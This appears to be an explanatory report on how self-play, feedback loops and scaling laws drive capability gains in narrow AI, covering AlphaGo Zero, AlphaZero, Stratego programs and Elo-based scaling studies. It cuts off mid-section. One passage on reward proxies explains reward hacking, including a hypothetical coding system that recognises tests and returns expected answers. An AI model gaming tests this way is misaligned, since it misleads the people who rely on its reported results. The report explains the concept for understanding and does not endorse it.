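# Feedback loops and deep learning as drivers of rapid capability gains in narrow AI systems

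## What is a narrow AI system, and what makes it improve?

A narrow AI system is competent at one task or a small family of closely related tasks. Examples include chess programs and programs that predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. General-purpose systems, such as chatbots, can translate, write programs and answer questions with a single trained model. Narrow systems can still outperform people at their particular tasks. The chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts Go, shogi (Japanese chess) and protein structure among the tasks at which machines have since become superhuman.

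Engineers and grandmasters hand-coded much of the chess knowledge in programs like Deep Blue. Newer systems acquire their knowledge through training, and a few have gone from random play to superhuman strength within a day.

### A function with adjustable numbers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It transforms input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. For a chess network, the input encodes a position on the board, and the output might be a single number v between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, usually on very large datasets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, today's general-purpose models are built on deep learning, as the game programs are.

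Training changes a network's parameters to make its outputs less wrong, as measured by a number called the loss. If the network outputs v for a position and the game ended with result z, an obvious choice of loss is the squared error, (z − v)². Suppose a network has only one parameter, w, and its output for some position is v = w. If w is 0.2 and the game ended in a win, so z = 1, the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The slope of the loss at that point is −2 × (1 − 0.2) = −1.6, so raising w slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the slope. With a step size of 0.1, w goes up by 0.16 to 0.36 and the loss drops to about 0.41.

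Training a real network does this for all its parameters at once on a batch of examples, then repeats it on the next batch. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero for 700,000 such steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions.

All positions share the same parameters, so a change that improves the output for one position also shifts the output for others. This is why a trained network can give sensible answers for positions that were never in its data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) calls the ability to handle situations unlike those already encountered "generalisation", and distinguishes several degrees of it. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs shows only "local" generalisation, which means it can handle new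 examples of a familiar kind if its training examples covered that kind densely enough. Much of what follows concerns ways to produce that dense coverage efficiently for narrow systems.

### Examples and rewards

The simplest training data is a set of inputs paired with correct answers. A system that acts, by moving pieces or choosing the next word of a text, has a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each possible action a in situation s. Imitation learning adjusts the policy to match an expert's choices. A common loss is −log π(a*|s), where a* is the expert's action. This loss falls from 2.3 to 0.7 as the probability the network gives the expert's action rises from 0.1 to 0.5. When developers train a language model this way on example answers, the procedure is called supervised fine-tuning.

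A system can learn comparatively quickly by imitating an expert, but the expert's skill largely determines how good the system becomes. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a network to copy a search program that plays Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges. They used 400,000 positions, each labelled with the program's choices. The trained network won 87 of 162 games against the program, so the two were roughly equal.

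Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it correct answers. The system acts and receives a number (the reward), and training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, quote the standard textbook's description of this as "learning from interaction what to do". The system's performance isn't limited by an expert's skill, but the reward provides little information. In a board game, it may be one number at the very end, which doesn't show which moves deserved the credit. Anthony and colleagues list slow convergence and high variance among the usual complaints.

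The reward comes from a verifier, which is anything that judges an output, such as the rules of a game, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a suite of software tests, or another model. AlphaZero's verifier was the rules of the game it was playing, which scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. Winning was the whole task, so the measured reward matched the intended goal.

Few tasks outside games have a reward that measures exactly what designers want, so designers use a proxy, a reward that approximates it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) traces such proxies to objectives written by hand and to rewards inferred from human feedback, which may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. Either kind can lead to reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better. For example, a programming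 system rewarded for the number of tests it passes could write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and showed how hard it is to rule out. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. When all policies that choose actions probabilistically are considered, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant, which means either that the proxy is useless for training or that there is nothing to achieve. Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, though whether a given training run goes wrong is an empirical question.

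*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking has occurred when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. Under this strict test, a system whose score climbs while its real performance stays the same would not count as reward hacking. The broader sense of the term is more useful for judging whether a reported gain is genuine, because it includes such cases.

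### Three cycles, two of them feedback loops

Talk of AI systems improving "in a loop" covers three different cycles.

One way a narrow AI system improves is through gradient descent on a fixed dataset, which changes the system's parameters at every step but leaves the data the same. A classifier that passes fifty times over the same million labelled photographs gets better, but the photographs contain limited information, and eventually further passes yield no improvement. Every trained network goes through this cycle. In this report, "feedback loop" refers to a different cycle, in which a system's outputs are scored or filtered and then used to train its next version.

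A system that makes its own training data meets that definition. In the Hex work of Anthony and colleagues, the network played against itself to produce positions, a slow search looked for moves better than the network's first choice, and a new network trained on those moves. The new network then guided the next search, making it stronger. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes the same loop in AlphaZero and its predecessor. Reinforcement learning by trial and error also meets the definition, because the policy trains on experience produced by its own actions. Unlike a fixed dataset, the data in these systems can improve along with the system.

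Users can also provide the feedback. They accept, correct, rate or abandon what a product gives them, and the developer trains the next version on the record of those responses. This is deployment feedback, a feedback loop in which users act as the verifier. It runs only as fast as people respond, and their judgements are as noisy as other human feedback. Collecting the record without training on it does not create a feedback loop.

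One turn of a feedback loop may contain thousands of gradient steps. These cycles also occur outside games. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements in general-purpose AI have come increasingly from post-training (further training after a model's initial training run) and from extra computing when the model is used. Earlier gains came largely from larger models, more data and more computing power in the initial run.

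Chollet argues that unlimited training data lets experimenters reach any level of skill at a task, which hides how poorly the system might generalise. A feedback loop with a good verifier is one of the easiest ways yet found to reach high skill like this, so high skill in a system trained this way is weak evidence that it would do well at other tasks.

### How narrow is narrow?

The boundary between narrow and general AI is blurred, even in official definitions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes narrow AI as trained for a specific task, with correspondingly limited knowledge. Its predecessor, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), also counts systems that do "a few very similar tasks" as narrow, but classifies a system as general-purpose if it does a wide variety of tasks within one field, such as structural biology.

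Self-driving cars can be classed as narrow or broad, depending on the criterion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts systems by the range of tasks they perform, and classes self-driving cars as narrow. Chollet sorts them by the range of surprises they can handle within a task, and would credit a fully self-driving car with "broad" generalisation because roads present situations that its designers could not have foreseen. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general.

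Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the generality of AI systems on a scale from G.0 to G.5. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, is at G.1 because it mastered a single task and cannot transfer that skill even to closely related tasks. G.2 systems master a family of related tasks, such as playing board games. ChatGPT-3.5 is at G.3 because it works across domains that require different abilities. A G.5 system would cover every human cognitive task.

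AlphaZero looks like a clear case of G.2. Silver and colleagues applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi, with the same network architecture and almost the same settings, and in each game the result defeated a leading program. But they trained a separate network for each game, and Plaat points out that the trained shogi network cannot play Go well. The chess network's output covers 4,672 possible moves, the shogi network's 11,259 and the Go network's 362, so a chess network cannot even represent a Go move.

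AlphaZero is thus a general method, a training procedure that works in several domains, but every system it produced was narrow. Chollet argues that we confuse the two because of our experience with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. We wrongly make the same inference about machines. The program that wins the games may lack this general ability, which may lie instead in the training procedure or in the researchers who devised it.

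The method's generality had limits. AlphaZero started with perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to look ahead and to score the result, and it played only three board games, a small sample of the world's tasks. Showing that one method works in many domains also takes different evidence from showing that one trained system does.

### Measuring a gain

Accuracy, the share of correct answers on a test set kept out of training, is the usual measure for tasks with right answers. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but, as Chollet observes, developers who aim for high scores are tempted to take shortcuts on everything the test leaves out. The loss is a finer measure because it improves as a model becomes more confident in the right answer, even before its answer changes. Many scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from computing power, data or model size) are designed to predict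 the loss.

Neither number necessarily tracks performance at the actual task. Anthony and colleagues trained two Hex networks that failed to predict the search program's move 47.0% and 47.7% of the time. The second network was stronger in play by 50 ± 13 rating points, despite its slightly higher error rate. Its training had penalised errors less where two moves were about equally good, so it was less accurate on choices that hardly mattered and more accurate on those that did.

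Those points are on the Elo scale, which the chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a 400-point lead (d = 400), the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The stronger player can expect to score about 91 points in 100 games. The expected score is 0.5 for equal ratings, 0.57 for a 50-point lead, and 0.99 for an 800-point lead. Each additional 400 points of rating lead multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

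Elo has no ceiling, so it can record progress long after an accuracy score would have reached 100%. But a rating is relative to one pool of opponents. A program rated only against its own earlier versions could gain many points without anyone learning how well it would play against other opponents. Draws also distort ratings. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, then a champion program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% converts to a lead of only about 100 Elo points.

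Even when a gain is well measured, people can dispute what it means. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky stressed that computer Go had gone in two years from no program coming close to beating a professional to strongly superhuman play. He conceded that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI", but still took the speed as evidence against the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and specialised components in each field. Yudkowsky's argument uses the speed of one narrow system's improvement to draw conclusions about what AI might do across many domains, and that step needs separate support. What makes some gains fast, and how far do they extend beyond the task that produced them?

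## How does a system get better by playing against itself?

Self-play is training on games that a system plays against itself or its earlier versions. A beginner that plays only other beginners has no stronger player to learn from, but in 2017 DeepMind's researchers showed that a neural network could learn from a search program that used the network's own predictions. Their system, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol.

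Versions of AlphaGo before AlphaGo Zero depended on human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Fan, which defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, had one network for choosing moves and another for judging positions. DeepMind first trained the move-choosing network to predict human experts' moves, then refined it with reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, worked similarly. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to imitate. Its designers gave it only the rules and the stones on the board, and it used a single network both to choose moves and to judge positions.

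### One turn of the loop

The network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for every move and a value v, which estimates how the game will end. In an invented position with three legal moves, A, B and C, the network might output p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and v = 0.1, which means it favours A and rates the player to move as very slightly ahead.

Before choosing a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations one at a time. For each move, the search records N, the number of times it has tried the move, and Q, the average value of the positions that followed. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest Q + U, where U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N). At the start, all three moves have the same Q and their bonuses are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.2, so the search tries A. That halves A's bonus to 0.25, and if the Qs are still equal, the search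 tries B next. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program runs the network on it once and averages the value into the Q of every move along the path.

Suppose that after 800 simulations the search has visited A 200 times, B 520 times and C 80 times. The network preferred A, but the positions that followed B kept looking better, so B's Q rose and drew more visits. The search's move probabilities π are the shares of visits:

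π = (200/800, 520/800, 80/800) = (0.25, 0.65, 0.10)

In the general formula, π is proportional to N^(1/τ), where a "temperature" τ controls how heavily the program weights the most-visited move. Here τ = 1.

The program picks a move at random according to π, then searches again for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a stored position if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Each position goes into the training data with its π and its z, and gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

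loss = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value, which is 0.81 in the example if the player went on to win. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, which is smallest when the two match. The third term penalises large parameters to stop the network from fitting chance features of particular games. The constant c sets the strength of this penalty.

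In the example, the cross-entropy starts at

−(0.25 log 0.5 + 0.65 log 0.3 + 0.10 log 0.2) ≈ 1.12

Training pushes the cross-entropy down towards about 0.86, the value it would have if the network matched π exactly. It can't fall to zero, because π spreads its probability over three moves.

A network of this kind computes p from a raw score for each move, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each score is p − π. The slopes are 0.25 for A, −0.35 for B and 0.10 for C, so gradient descent lowers the scores of A and C and raises B's. Real steps are much smaller, but one step of size 1 on the scores would reduce the cross-entropy to about 0.96 and change p to about (0.39, 0.43, 0.18), making B the most probable move.

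The updated network then plays the next games. When a similar position comes up, the search favours B from the start and can spend more of its simulations looking further ahead from that move.

### Why search can teach the network

Silver and colleagues describe search as a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. Both p and π depend on the same network, but p comes from one evaluation of the current position, while π draws on hundreds of evaluations of later positions. Averaging these evaluations reduces some of the network's errors. Lines that reach the end of the game need no estimate, because their result is known exactly from the rules.

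The final result, z, helps training even when the network is still random. A game between two very weak players still has a winner, so z contains some information about which positions are good. Positions near the end are easiest to judge from these results, and search can use those judgements to choose better moves earlier in the game.

Search added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating. After 40 days of training, the network had a rating of 3,055 when it simply played the move it gave the highest probability, and 5,185 when it used search. AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat Fan Hui, rated 3,144 in the same tournament, with its search running on 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore made AlphaGo Zero's network nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, even without any lookahead.

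Anthony and colleagues called the same idea expert iteration in their work on Hex, with the slow search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. The pace of improvement depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. If search stopped finding better moves than the network's own, the network would have nothing more to learn from imitating it.

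The Hex experiments also measured how much a trained network helps the search. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without it. Running the network made the search about twice as slow, but it helped far more than using that time for extra simulations. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original unguided search.

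### Days, games and hardware

DeepMind's researchers trained AlphaGo Zero twice, first with a smaller network for 3 days and then with a larger one for 40. Silver, Hubert and colleagues then simplified and generalised the method as AlphaZero. The papers report these runs:

| System | Self-play games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
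| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Master was a hard opponent, having beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. It used almost the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games and took hand-designed inputs.

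The three-day run overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 3 hours the program was greedily capturing stones, much as a human beginner does, and by 19 hours its play showed the basics of territory and influence. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves, to test whether human games would have helped. The human-trained network started out stronger and remained better at predicting what people would play, but the self-trained program beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

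Network design also contributed to the gains. In another experiment, the researchers trained four networks on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games, so any difference in strength came from the networks. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's network design with a residual network, in which information can skip past layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more.

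The short training times in the table depended on large amounts of hardware. AlphaGo Zero played its matches on one machine with four TPUs (Google's processors for neural networks), but generating its training games took far more hardware. Each move took about 0.4 seconds of search. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games would take more than 12 years to play one after another, so around 1,500 games must have been running at any time during the three days. AlphaZero's nine hours of chess training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the network.

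Self-play is well suited to running on many machines at once. Anthony and colleagues note that most of the time in expert iteration goes to search, and that separate machines can search different positions while exchanging very little data. Adding machines therefore reduces the time training takes, but not the total computation.

Better methods can reduce the computation that self-play requires. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports a fiftyfold reduction relative to comparable systems. His program KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, whereas ELF had needed thousands for two weeks. Some of Wu's improvements relied on knowledge of Go, but many would work in other domains. KataGo later turned out to have exploitable weaknesses, but they don't negate the reduction in computation.

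### Games with hidden pieces

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Players see where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are. A search like AlphaGo Zero's can't simply start from the current position, because part of that position is hidden.

Bluffing causes a deeper problem, because the value of a bluff depends on what the player would have done with a different piece and on what the opponent believes about that. Charging forward with a weak piece frightens an opponent only if strong pieces often charge in the same way.

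Ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without improving in games like rock-paper-scissors. If two copies of a system mostly play rock, training shifts them to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. The solution is to choose among the three at random with equal probability, which leaves an opponent nothing to exploit.

DeepMind's Stratego system DeepNash (2022) learned through self-play using an algorithm called Regularized Nash Dynamics. According to *Physics Today*, the algorithm repeatedly transforms the game by adding a "regularization policy". *Stratego Master*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that DeepNash earned rewards for winning, taking pieces, and keeping its move probabilities close to those of this reference policy. The researchers updated the reference policy and repeated the self-play until the reference policy stopped changing. DeepNash won 84% of its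 games against people on the Gravon website and ranked third there in April 2022.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue that DeepNash's play on Gravon wasn't at top human level. They say that most strong players had already left Gravon, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including to most of the highest-ranked players it met. These criticisms come from a rival team, but the championship record supports them.

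The same team's system, Ataraxos, has a stronger claim. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the system's publication to the 1 October 2026 issue of *Nature*. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn from the same self-play games. To prevent the circling, the researchers penalise the move network for straying too far from random play and limit the size of each update. Early in training the penalty is heavy and the updates are large, and both then shrink. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too quickly, the system made rapid early gains but became predictable, often easy to exploit, and less able to keep learning.

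Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Ataraxos doesn't use search to produce its training games. Its networks choose directly for both sides, and training raises the probability of choices that lead to better results than expected. This is still a feedback loop, but it isn't expert iteration, because the networks don't learn by imitating a slower expert's moves.

Ataraxos uses search when it plays an opponent. A separate "belief" network, trained on self-play games in which the pieces' true identities are recorded, learns to guess hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, plays out each candidate move from them and raises the probability of choosing the moves that did well.

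Search raised Ataraxos from 2,095 to 2,218 Elo in the researchers' tests, a much smaller gain than AlphaGo Zero's. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that kept the search's choices close to the move network's, the rating fell to 1,733, well below that of the network without search. The search had exploited quirks of the move network, which played both sides in its simulations, and this failed against other opponents. Search improves a policy only if the simulated opponent plays enough like the real one.

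Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, for a score of 85%. Niemeijer knew its strategy wouldn't change, so he could look for weaknesses between games, and the organisers paid him extra for wins and draws. Twenty games against one person is a small sample, but Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. The researchers couldn't test it against DeepNash because, according to DeepMind, the older system's code no longer runs.

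Ataraxos learned from 163 million self-play games. The main training run took one week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and the belief network took four days on four more. The estimated total cost was less than $8,000 at 2025 rental prices. The team estimates that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. The comparison is rough because the DeepNash figure relies on one of its researchers' memory of the hardware and training time, and the $8,000 covers only the final training runs, not salaries or earlier experiments. But cheaper processors can't explain the whole difference, because DeepNash needed about 5.5 billion games, over 30 times as many.

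Sokota and colleagues also applied their techniques to three other games. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, their program beat three two-time world champions. Other programs set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player competes against two. All of these programs are called Ataraxos, but each is a separate narrow system, as with AlphaZero.

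### What made these loops work

The successes share four conditions. First, the rules are exact, so a simulated game is the same as a real one and nothing the system learns depends on a mistake in the simulator. Second, the result is unambiguous. AlphaGo Zero can't get the scoring program to count a loss as a win, which removes the usual route to reward hacking.

Simulated games also take very little time. During its week of training, Ataraxos averaged about 340,000 moves and other game steps per second. At the pace of the Niemeijer match, 163 million games would take more than 400,000 years. Fast simulation also helped in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players can see only part of the map. Straka and Schmid, in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report reaching first place among more than 5,000 players with modest computing resources and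 a simple training method. Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports a 10,000-fold simulator speedup and 260 billion training steps.

The fourth condition is an opponent that keeps pace with the learner. A game between equals provides one bit of information, because each side is equally likely to win. If the learner wins 99% of the time, the result provides only about 0.08 bits on average. Against a fixed opponent, nearly every game soon ends the same way, and the result no longer distinguishes good moves from bad ones. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner.

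These conditions don't guarantee success. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from heaps. The rules and the result are clear, and mathematicians know the best move in every position. Yet Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes research on Nim which found that learning patterns isn't enough. If whoever takes the last match wins, a player facing heaps of 1, 2 and 3 will lose against perfect play, but adding one match to any heap turns the position into a win. That may explain the finding, because a network that treats similar positions alike will struggle when such small differences reverse the answer.

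Self-play is also harder for robots because they can't play millions of physical games. Developers instead train them in simulators that only approximate friction, motors and collisions. A trick that exploits an error in the simulated physics may win in simulation but fail on a real pitch. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind randomly varied the simulated physics so that their players couldn't rely on one version of it. They trained the players partly by self-play, then transferred them to small humanoid robots without further training. The robots walked 181% faster than with a hand-written controller. The robotics company Skild AI announced a robot soccer result in September 2026, but this remains the company's own claim.

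## How much do more computing power and data buy?

Ataraxos and AlphaZero needed very different amounts of hardware. Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how much such systems would improve with more computing power. They train a series of small systems, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate to amounts of computing power that nobody has used yet.

### The power law for prediction error

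The best-known scaling laws describe networks that predict something, such as the next word of a text or the label of a photograph. The usual form is

L = E + kC^(−α)

Here L is the loss on examples kept out of training, and C is the computing power spent on training, usually counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). E is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power developers used, because many texts can continue in more than one way. The constants k and α come from fitting the formula to measurements. Only the second term, the reducible error, shrinks as C grows.

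With α = 0.05, multiplying C by ten cuts the reducible error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. If E is 1 and the reducible error also starts at 1, three successive tenfold increases bring the loss from 2.00 to 1.89, 1.79 and 1.71. Halving the reducible error would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible error follows a straight line, so improvement looks steady even though each step takes ten times as much computing power as the one before.

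Error falls with the amount of training data in a similar way. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues measured this across a broad range of applications, which they believed nobody had done before. Most earlier work had given exponents of 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the data would cut the reducible error by 68%. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and colleagues described the 2017 results as very consistent across vision, language and speech, but pointed out that those results gave no way to predict a particular model's error.

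Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, recount how advice on balancing model size and data later changed. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss follows power laws in model size, data and computing power over several orders of magnitude. They advised developers with more computing power to enlarge the model faster than the dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found instead that the two should grow at the same pace. Training a language model takes roughly 6ND FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. Under Hoffmann's rule, a developer with 100 times the computing power should use ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

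Both teams fitted their laws to runs they had completed. Zheng and colleagues point out that neither team checked its predictions on larger runs. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek did so only in 2024. A formula with several adjustable constants can match past results closely and still forecast badly.

### Playing strength in board games

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found that a network's error on test positions was a poor predictor of its playing strength. The same was true of the Hex networks of Anthony and colleagues. Studies of self-play therefore measure playing strength directly, using Elo ratings.

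The Elo scale is already logarithmic. Suppose each player has a strength γ, and player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). A player's Elo rating is then 400 × log₁₀ γ, so a player with ten times the strength has a lead of 400 points. If strength grows with computing power as γ ∝ C^a, then

Elo = 400a × log₁₀ C + constant

and every tenfold increase in computing power adds 400a points.

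Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero programs to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other. He then compared the strongest program at each amount of computing power. Between random play and perfect play, their ratings rose by about 500 Elo points with each tenfold increase in computing power.

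Jones's rule of thumb is that a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the time. He noticed that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. Neumann and Gros point out that these odds correspond to a = 1, or 400 points per tenfold increase in computing power. The slope that Jones measured is closer to a = 1.3, which would give the better-resourced program about 70% of the wins.

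The computing power needed for perfect play grows quickly but regularly with board size. Each extra row and column multiplied the minimum by about seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplied it by nearly 120,000. Jones could predict results on large boards from fits to results on small ones, and the predictions improved quickly as he added board sizes. All the training took about 500 hours of graphics-processor time. Computing power can also be used to search for moves during a game. On the 9×9 board, using ten times as much computing power for training cut the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen.

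A steady gain from each tenfold increase in computing can seem sudden because the first increases happen quickly. A training run on fixed hardware has used ten times as much computing after ten hours as after one, but the next tenfold increase takes until the hundredth hour. This helps explain why self-play programs improve so much in their first day.

Neumann and Gros studied Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. In both games they found a = 0.55, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase. They don't know why Hex gave a much steeper slope. The difference may come from the game itself, or from Jones making his networks deeper as well as wider, while theirs all had the same depth.

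As in AlphaZero's training, generating games took almost all of this computing power, with about 2,000 evaluations of the network for every pass that updated it. Additional computing power would therefore largely go toward generating more data.

Part of the available computing power should still go into a bigger network. In both games, the best network for ten times the computing power was about four times as large, and reaching a given strength took the least computing power when training stopped well before the network had finished improving. By this trend, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much smaller than ideal for the computing power DeepMind used, although a trend from Connect Four may not hold for Go.

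The gains stopped when the programs approached perfect play. The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. This limit comes from the task itself, so a better training method couldn't have raised it.

Neumann and Gros also inferred a scaling law from a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues of humanoid players trained for football. The players' Elo ratings seemed to rise with the logarithm of experience, with an exponent of about 0.5, so ten times the experience added about 200 points. The players existed only in simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how fast physical robots would improve.

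### Forecasting a run a hundred times larger

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a scaling law could forecast reinforcement learning in two single-player video games. Starpilot is a spaceship shooter, and in Craftax the player gathers resources, fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. Both games generate new levels automatically, so a program can't succeed by memorising one.

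A single-player game has no opponent, so the researchers set up a tournament in which two programs separately played the same 1,024 generated levels, and the higher score won each level. They used the win rates to calculate an Elo rating for each program. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings from runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs and compared its predictions with the ratings from larger runs.

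At ten times the largest fitted budget, the prediction was 41 points too high in Starpilot and 44 points too low in Craftax. At a hundred times, it was about 80 points too high in both. An 80-point lead means an expected score of about 61%, so the larger runs were clearly weaker than predicted but still in the right range. The Craftax run nevertheless set a record with 54.0% of the maximum score, up from 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the previous record-holder.

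The Craftax result may show early flattening. With the network size that the scaling law recommended, the last tenfold increase added about 123 points, compared with the 224 that the fitted line predicted. Starpilot gained about 210, much closer to its predicted 241. One step in one game can't establish a slowdown, but both predictions at the largest scale were too high.

| Game | Elo gain per tenfold computing power | Expected score against a program with a tenth of the computing power | Study |
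|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hex | about 500 | 95% | Jones |
| Connect Four | 220 | 78% | Neumann and Gros |
| Pentago | 220 | 78% | Neumann and Gros |
| Starpilot | 241 | 80% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Craftax | 224 | 78% | Zheng and colleagues |

The last four rows are strikingly similar, but this could be a coincidence. In the board games, a win means beating an opponent, while in Starpilot and Craftax it means getting a higher score on the same level. A different definition of a win would have given different slopes.

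### Reinforcement learning of language models

Language models that train on mathematics problems receive a reward when a program confirms that their final answer is correct. Their score is usually a pass rate, the share of sampled answers that are right, which can't exceed 1. A straight line fitted to the pass rate against log C, where C is computing power, would eventually rise above 1, so researchers often fit a curve that levels off.

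Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after reinforcement learning with computing power C. R₀ is the pass rate at the start of the curve, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that point.

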